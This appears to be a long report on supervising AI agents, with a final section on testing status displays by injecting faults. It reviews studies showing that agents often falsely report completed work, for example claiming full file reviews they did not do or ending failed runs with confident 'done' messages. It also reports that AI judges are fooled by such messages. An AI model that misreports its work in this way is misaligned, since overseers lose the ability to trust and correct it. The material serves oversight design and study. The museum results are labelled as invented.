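*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can catch an agent's mistakes by reading its record of what it did. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. The interface displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

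In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The table counts an attempt as wrong if an error remained after the participant's supervision, and excludes attempts that ran out of time or had technical faults.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

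In the pizza error, the log showed a false status. After the participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order, the log listed three items as added. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. An estimated price looks the same as a real one unless the display marks it as an estimate, as with the estimated positions on the Royal Majesty's chart.

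The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary described the result in text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements overall | Average time |
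|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, which suggests why the flowchart did worst. An agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still copy down the wrong number, and a flowchart shows the order but not the number.

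For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the supporting part of the record, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half the agent's answers were wrong.

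The results use an effect size called Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of how much individual results vary:

*g* = (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation × a correction for small samples

For example, people who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

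| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken overall | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

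The intervals are wide because the study was small. Three of the four include zero, so the interface may have had no effect on time or accuracy. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from good answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old interface. On these figures, the new interface helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident when they missed one.

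The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The tick looked like the result of a check but only repeated the agent's report. Accuracy might also have differed more if participants had been unable to use the browser, because many redid the task themselves.

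### What agent products put on the screen

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) studies two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator (now part of ChatGPT Agent). *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a free interface for people who run several agents at once. Manus, Operator and AgentGUI all show users both an account of the agent's work and some view of the work itself, as Magentic-UI does.

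| Product | Account of the work | View of the work itself | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Plan, description of each action, summaries | Live browser and screenshots | Edit the plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions |
| Manus | Outline of steps, action log, progress indicators | Live view of the agent's computer | Take over the computer |
| Operator | Chat messages | Preview of the computer inside the chat, which the user can enlarge | Take over, for example to log in |
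| AgentGUI | Feed that separates reasoning from tool requests and responses; timeline | Terminal output and file previews | Redirect the agent with a message, edit the task |

A live view is better evidence than a description because it shows the actual website, but it only helps if somebody is looking at the right moment. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the ticket price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

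More text does not solve this problem. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who were new to such agents use them to plan holidays, make slides and decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Participants generally completed the tasks, but the researchers identified five barriers, including an overwhelming amount of communication from the agents and the need to trust them before seeing evidence that they deserved it.

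Better organisation helps people look things up. Zhao and colleagues asked eight people questions about recorded runs, such as which files an agent had produced. With AgentGUI, participants took 90 seconds per question on average and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. One low score with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The questions were about what a run contained, which is easier to find in a record than whether the agent's answer was correct.

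### How developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. One said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" They put most of their effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent and reviewing the result.

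By contrast, most of the agent users whom Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched their agents. Task size may explain the difference. Dhanorkar and colleagues' developers broke their work into small pieces that an agent finished quickly, so they could easily wait. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, which may also have shaped their habits.

Reviewing everything an agent produced took too long, so the developers relied on four shortcuts:

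- They treated the plan as a guide to what the agent had done. But the agent writes the plan before it acts, so the plan is no evidence that any step took place.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results come from running the code, which makes them much better evidence than a plan. But as Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out, tests that an agent writes can share its mistaken assumptions.
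- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd. This can catch a missing file, but an explanation that fits the code may still describe the wrong code.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Stopping an agent partway was also of limited use. Some developers found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. After each correction, developers felt they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed something else.

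Neither these interviews nor the Magentic-UI studies report how often people approve requests or interrupt a run. An approval rate would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were faulty. Approving 98% of requests would be reasonable if nearly all were sound, but alarming if half were faulty. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide, warns that harmless requests push people towards a more permissive setting. It presents this as a belief based on a single observation, unlike the design rules it has tested.

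### How often agents report work they have not done

Published rates of false completion range from a few per cent to more than 80%. Much of this spread arises because studies count different things as false completions and divide by different totals.

| Study | What counts as a false report | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reviews, 12 models | The agent left at least one file unread, and its report claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
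| The same | The same | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Customer service, 8 models | The final message described a completed action, but the task had failed | Failed runs | 35.6% |
| The same | The same | All runs | 6.2% |
| Personal apps, 4 older models | The agent recorded "success", but automatic tests found that the task had failed | Failed runs in which the agent recorded a result | 75.8% |
| Altered browser tasks, 4 of the 6 text-based agents | The agent declared the task finished, but it had failed | Runs the agent declared finished | 54% to 85%, depending on the agent |

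In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs, and recorded every file the agents opened. A file counted as read if even one distinctive line from it reached the model, yet the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of reviews. In just over half of those cases, the report explicitly claimed a complete review. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

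These false reports hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew that the review had gaps.

Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates they found do not generalise to everyday work. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it.

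*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), the source of the customer service and personal app figures, compared what agents reported with the final state of the database. Neither percentage for customer service measures how often a report of "done" is false, which is what a supervisor who sees one wants to know. Of 9,876 runs, 8,146 succeeded and 616 ended in a false report of success. If every successful run also ended with a report of success, about 7% of such reports were false, a rate low enough for people to get used to believing them.

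AI developers publish some evidence of their own in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. One of Anthropic's cards, quoted in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

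That is a large improvement, but in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Fable 5's reports were misleading in 40 runs out of 100. So a low rate on one kind of report is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Progress has also been uneven, since Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as "less honest under pressure" than its other recent models because it more often followed instructions to assert things that were contradicted by information it had.

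User complaints show that the problem also occurs outside tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) identified 679 cases in which users described an agent misreporting what it had done. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that one had not changed. People who post complaints are not a representative sample, so the count cannot show how common such errors are.

Agents can also fail to report success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move around and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 runs but did not report this in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead.

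Training may be one cause of false reports. If the people or programs that score an agent's work see only its final message, a confident false report can score as high as a true one, and an honest admission of failure may score lower. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its o3 model, then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models came out after that change but still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. The study did not test why.

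### Reading the result from the outside system

The most direct remedy is to take the status from the system that the action was supposed to change. After the filter purchase, the harness could fetch the order page and display the quantity, price and delivery dates. It should display them directly, because a summary written by the agent would be another self-reported status.

For a file review, the outside record is the harness's log of which files the agent opened. A line such as "Opened 41 of 60 files" next to the agent's summary would have exposed every incomplete review in Smyth and colleagues' study. The count would not show how carefully the agent read. In 18% of the reviews where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

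Independent checking may reduce false reports. In Advani's results, false reports made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the state of the system, the share was 3%. But only the telecom tasks allowed this check, and they may have differed in other ways, so Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

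The harness can read some outside systems more easily than others. A structured connection to a shop can return the order as labelled fields, but if the agent works by clicking on web pages, the harness may have only a screenshot to interpret. Some effects have no convenient record. For example, a mail server's records can show that it sent a message, but not that the right person read it.

A status may be read correctly even when the result is wrong. If the agent ordered two filters of the wrong size, the order page will still confirm two filters. Similarly, Zhu and Cai point out that a "completed" status in the Model Context Protocol or A2A does not establish that the result is what the user wanted. Somebody has to compare the record with the original request.

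### Checkers that demand evidence

AgentGUI gives that comparison to a separate AI model, which it calls a manager. The manager works through a task in stages:

1. It splits the task into criteria that it can verify.
2. It collects evidence for each criterion from the agent's record and from the files the agent produced.
3. It judges each criterion against the evidence and writes a report.
4. It marks the task as solved, or sends the agent back to work with the report.

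Zhao and colleagues tested this by having an agent produce 15 documents from a made-up patient chart of 98 files. They used four sizes of a small open model as the agent, measured in billions of adjustable values, and ran each size 50 times.

| Size of the agent's model | Runs completed before the audit | Runs completed after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
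| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The manager used no more than 1% of the text that the models processed, so the audits added little computation. But the scoring program checked only whether the documents existed, not whether their contents were right. Some of the gain may also have come from the second attempt itself, because the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the audit. The manager audited only runs that the scoring program had already found incomplete, so the experiment did not measure how often the manager would send an agent back to redo finished work.

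A checker that reads only the agent's record can do little better than chance. Advani asked five AI models to judge whether customer service runs had succeeded, and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. The best result was 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the models the full task specification did not improve it.

The judges seem to have taken confident closing messages as evidence of success. They did no better when Advani tested them on bare lists of the agent's actions, apparently because they took a long list as a sign of completed work. A failed run can also end with a confident message or produce a long list of actions.

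A much simpler program, which learned the words and phrases that tend to appear in false successes, did better, scoring 0.83. If staff had time to review only one run in ten, it would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of the runs it picked out would be false alarms. It also lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It can therefore help staff decide which runs to review first, but it cannot replace checking the database.

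Adding more agents does not make a report independent either. When Smyth and colleagues required some agents to hand parts of the review to other agents, more reviews covered every file. But between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete had misleading reports, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 system card that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them.

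### Approval before an irreversible step

Checking an action afterwards is too late if an error would be hard to reverse, so Magentic-UI prompts the user for approval before irreversible actions. The harness has to enforce this by holding the action until the user answers, because the model may not follow an instruction to get approval first.

The wording of an agent's request can also mislead a supervisor. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation, because the model writes the explanation. It recommends that the harness show its own warning first, in a separate row. For the filter purchase, that row might read "Payment: $54 to a shop you have not used before", with the agent's reason underneath.

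The guide also covers unanswered requests. Treating silence as refusal keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it answers on the user's behalf. Waiting indefinitely, as four of the five harnesses tested in the guide did, avoids that but can hold up the work for hours. A single reminder after a delay is a compromise. If the user stops the agent, the harness should withdraw all the agent's open requests so that a late "yes" has no effect.

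An unclear reply from a supervisor can be as risky as no reply. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents that does not treat a reply as approval merely because it contains the word "approve", since "Don't approve this yet" contains it too. Asking again does much less harm than making a mistaken payment. The system also saves the agent's work before asking, so that the reply cannot refer to something that does not exist.

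Zhu and Cai object that a request for approval may come after the decision that mattered, a problem that none of these measures addresses. For example, an agent might reserve a hotel room at a non-refundable rate and then ask, "Shall I confirm the booking?" The screen shows a pending action, but the action is complete and the money is spent, so the question is only a notification. A designer can test for this by working out whether the charge would remain if the user pressed "Reject"; if it would, the request came too late.

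An agent's task often has no single moment of decision. Before it asks about payment, the agent may have given the user's address to a seller, let a cheaper offer expire or told a colleague that the trip is going ahead. Rejecting the payment undoes none of this. If the agent asked about every such step, people would get so many requests that they would start approving them routinely. The harness also has to recognise which steps are irreversible. This is fairly easy when the agent sends a structured payment order that states the amount, but much harder when it clicks a button on a web page, because the same click might open a form or buy a ticket.

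When the booking has already gone through, the message should report the charge and any deadline for cancelling, and leave out the question.

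## Design rules and how to test a display

Some rules on status displays are law and others are only advice, but nearly all leave the designer to decide what evidence is needed before the display shows a status. A display can follow the rules and still mislead people, so designers also need to test it by causing faults on purpose and finding out what supervisors believe.

### US aviation law

The most specific binding rule is 14 CFR 25.1329, a US regulation on airliner autopilots (eCFR, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*). Paragraph (i) requires the cockpit to show the current mode and any armed modes, transitions and reversions. In a reversion, the automation falls back to another mode by itself. Each pilot must be able to see these indications in all expected lighting.

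The paragraph also rules out using the position of a selector switch as the indication. The switch shows the mode the pilot commanded, but the autopilot may never have entered it or may have left it since.

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) cover new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so an older design can stay in use without meeting them.

Paragraph (i) might not have helped the crew of Asiana flight 214, because their display already showed each mode correctly. Paragraph (k) requires a caution when the autothrottle disengages, but theirs stayed engaged in "HOLD". Paragraph (h) might have helped more, because it requires a means of keeping the aircraft within its normal speed range while the flight guidance system is in use, and that protection does not depend on anyone reading a label.

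The US Department of Transportation's *Alert Functional Elements* (2013) collects FAA rules and guidance on cockpit messages. The guidance, which is not binding, states that mode labels alone may be insufficient, especially when pilots are busy, and recommends an alert where necessary. It also recommends a clear indication when a pilot's own commands conflict, for example when the pilot commands a climb and then selects an altitude below the aircraft. The commands on flight 214 conflicted in a similar way.

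The same collection quotes an industry standard that requires a cockpit message system to show whether each message is pending, accepted or rejected. The standard does not list "completed", so an instruction could show as accepted whether or not the aircraft had carried it out.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, is also binding but does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to monitor it, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

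In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

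Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery; instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery law.

Article 14 does not mention pending, in-progress or completed actions, and it does not require a display to show whether a stop order has worked. For example, a screen could show "Stopped" as soon as the supervisor pressed the button, even if the system took another ten seconds to halt safely. The delayed technical standards may cover these points.

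For biometric identification, the article requires in most cases that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second person adds little if both rely on the same misleading screen, as Citibank's payment showed.

Regulators can be more specific when they know which action a display has to show, as with the relief valve after Three Mile Island or lane changes under the UN rules. Article 14 covers very different systems, which may be why it describes what people must be able to do and leaves the display to the designer.

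### The NRC's guidelines

The NRC's guidelines for nuclear control rooms are the most detailed of these rules on action status, but they are not binding, and NRC staff may accept a design that departs from them. Six of the guidelines directly address what a supervisor needs to know about an automated action.

| Guideline | What the display should do | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
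| 9.1-8, progress | Show the progress of the current process, for example on a graph with the goal marked, and show clearly when it reaches the goal | How long a process can go without progress before it counts as stalled |
| 9.2-3, failure to start | Alert operators when automation should have started by itself but did not | How long to wait before the alert |
| 9.3-5, feedback | Confirm that the system has received an operator's input, and that the resulting action is complete | What evidence "complete" requires |
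| 9.4-5, mode changes | Notify operators before an automatic mode change and again when it happens | How much notice operators need to adjust |
| 9.5.2-1, task status | Under operation by consent, show all the tasks the automation has done and still has to do | How to show a task that only partly succeeded |
| 9.6-3, changes to the automation | Warn operators of a change they did not request, with adequate time to override it | How many seconds are adequate |

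Guideline 9.3-5 usefully separates receipt from completion. But a designer could argue that a display meets it by showing "complete" as soon as the controller has sent its last command. Such a display would have the same weakness as the lamp at Three Mile Island.

Other guidelines partly fill these gaps. Under Guideline 9.1-6, a display should show which inputs the automation is using and how good their data are. The crew of the Royal Majesty lacked this information when their chart switched to estimated positions. Under Guideline 9.4-3, a display should show how a new mode changes the automation's behaviour and the operator's responsibilities. This might have helped the pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing.

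### The FAA's standard for its own equipment

The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) covers systems and equipment that the agency buys or develops. The FAA applies it through its purchasing programmes, not as law. According to the foreword, using the standard requires expert judgement.

The FAA's *Automation*, the previous edition's chapter on the subject, dates from 2003. It calls for automation to keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and describes automation with poor feedback as "silent". The 2016 edition renumbered the requirements and limited each to a single "should" or "shall".

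The 2003 chapter uses "should" for this feedback but the stronger "shall" for testing. Designers must test automation in both normal and failure modes, under realistic conditions and with representative users. This may be the most useful requirement for action status, because a test can reveal problems that a reviewer with a checklist would miss, such as a "completed" label that appears when nothing has happened.

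### How to run the test

The testers cause one fault at a time so that they can tell which fault misled people. They use a simulator, or real equipment where the fault can do no harm.

1. Choose people who would really supervise the system, and give them their usual work to do during the test.
2. Mix runs that contain a fault with normal runs, in a different order for each person.
3. During each run, record what the display shows and what is really happening. The record of what is really happening must come from a source that the display does not use.
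4. Ask supervisors to report any problem as soon as they notice it, and record the time.
5. After a fixed period, hide the screen and ask about the affected action and several healthy ones. If the testers asked only about the affected action, the question would give the fault away.

Six faults make a good starting set for testing a display: a command has no effect, a reply gets lost, an action stalls, only some targets finish, data stop updating, and a stop request arrives late. Designers should add faults from their own incident records. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025) takes a similar approach for nuclear plants, using research and real events to examine how failing sensors, controllers and communication links affect operators.

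### A worked example with twelve doors

Suppose a museum has 12 outside doors with motorised locks. At closing time, a controller locks them one after another, taking five seconds for each. A guard watches a screen that lists each door as "Waiting", "Locking" or "Locked". The screen changes a door's status to "Locked" when the lock signals that its motor has run. The controller moves on to the next door without waiting for that signal.

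The testers cause the six faults as follows:

- No effect: they block the bolt of door 4. The motor runs, but the door stays unlocked.
- Lost reply: door 5 locks, but they intercept its reply.
- Stall: they halt the locking sequence after door 7. The controller keeps sending heartbeats.
- Some targets finish: they cut the power to the locks on doors 11 and 12.
- Old data: once every door has locked, they freeze the screen and unlock door 3 with a key.
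- Late stop: a colleague radios the guard to keep door 9 open for a delivery. The guard presses "Stop", but the testers delay the order until door 9 has locked.

Three minutes after each fault, the testers hide the screen and ask, "Is this door locked? If not, will it lock without your help?" In the normal run, they ask three minutes after the last door locks. The guard may also answer "I can't tell". The invented results below show how ten guards might score.

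| Run | True state | Screen | Right | Can't tell | Wrong | Median time to report a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, door 4 | Unlocked, will stay so | "Locked" | 0 | 0 | 10 | Nobody reported one |
| Lost reply, door 5 | Locked | "Locking" | 1 | 5 | 4 | 45 seconds |
| Stall, door 8 | Unlocked, will stay so | "Waiting" | 6 | 1 | 3 | 80 seconds |
| Some targets finish, door 11 | Unlocked, will stay so | "Locking", under a banner reading "Closing complete" | 4 | 0 | 6 | Over 3 minutes |
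| Old data, door 3 | Unlocked, will stay so | "Locked" | 0 | 0 | 10 | Nobody reported one |
| Late stop, door 9 | Locked | "Stopped" at once; the door changes to "Locked" seconds later | 5 | 1 | 4 | 70 seconds |
| Normal run, door 6 | Locked | "Locked" | 10 | 0 | 0 | No false reports |

Across the six faults, the guards gave 16 right answers out of 60. The individual rows are more useful than that total because some mistakes matter much more than others. A guard who wrongly thinks door 5 is unlocked only takes a short walk, but one who wrongly thinks door 4 is locked leaves the museum open all night. Of the 37 wrong answers, 29 concerned a door that was really unlocked.

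"Can't tell" is the best answer for door 5, because nothing on the screen shows whether it locked. The one guard who answered "locked" was guessing. Testers should therefore ask guards what they would do next, and count "can't tell" as a success if the guard would check the door.

The test needs both of the first two faults. A screen that showed "Locked" as soon as the controller sent a command would pass when the reply got lost, but only by luck, and would fail when the bolt jammed. The test also needs the normal run, because without it a screen that warned about every door every night could pass.

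### Finding what to fix

Comparing the screen with the true state shows whether the information or its presentation is at fault. For doors 3 and 4, the screen was wrong, so a larger or brighter label would only make the false status easier to see. The museum needs to connect the screen to a sensor on each bolt and mark old data as unknown. For door 8, the screen was accurate, since the door had not started to lock, but three guards did not realise it never would lock. The screen needs a message such as "Sequence stopped after door 7".

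The reporting time has two parts as well:

time to report = time until the screen shows a sign of trouble + time until the supervisor notices and reports it

In the stall, door 8 should have locked within five seconds, so the screen showed a sign of trouble almost at once, but the guards took about 75 seconds more to report it. A clear message could have saved them far more time than faster data, which could have saved at most five seconds. When the bolt jammed, the screen never showed a sign of trouble, so even a perfectly attentive guard could not have reported it.

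When testers calculate these times, they must include people who never report the problem. Only four of the ten guards reported the unpowered doors. If those four took 60 seconds on average, a table that left out the other six would make the display look quick to read, even though most guards missed the fault.

After changing the display, the museum should repeat all the runs, because a fix can cause new problems. For example, if the screen marks a door as unknown after ten seconds without a reply, a slow network could produce false warnings every evening. The new bolt sensors can also fail, so the next test should include a sensor fault.

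### What a pass would not establish

Suppose the museum fixes the display and all ten guards then notice the jammed bolt. Guards in general might still miss it fairly often. If each guard independently had a 25% chance of missing it, all ten would still notice it in about 6% of tests (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). To be 95% confident that fewer than one guard in 20 would miss it, the museum would need to test 59 guards without a miss. Few organisations can do that for every fault, so a small test is much better at finding a bad display than at proving one is good.

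The test also covers only the faults that somebody thought of. The designers of the Therac-25 could have tested a disconnected dose sensor without learning what an overloaded one would read. Faults can occur together, and six faults make 15 possible pairs. A power cut might jam several bolts and freeze the screen, which might then not show that the bolts had jammed.

A pass applies only to the version tested. This matters particularly for AI agents because developers often replace the underlying model, and testers need to run the test again when they do. An agent may also respond differently to the same fault on different runs, so testers need to repeat each fault several times.

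Passing the test also wouldn't show how well guards perform after months without a fault. In the example, six out of seven runs contain a fault, and the guards know they are being tested. In real use, a bolt might jam once in two years, or about one evening in 700. A guard who has seen "Closing complete" on hundreds of evenings may barely look at the list of doors and could easily miss an unexpected fault, as pilots often missed unexpected events in the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled.

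Unannounced drills during ordinary work can narrow this gap. A manager could block a bolt one evening without telling the guard on duty, while a colleague stands by the door to keep the museum safe. But frequent drills teach guards to expect faults, so guards who are drilled every month will probably perform better than they would after two years without a fault.
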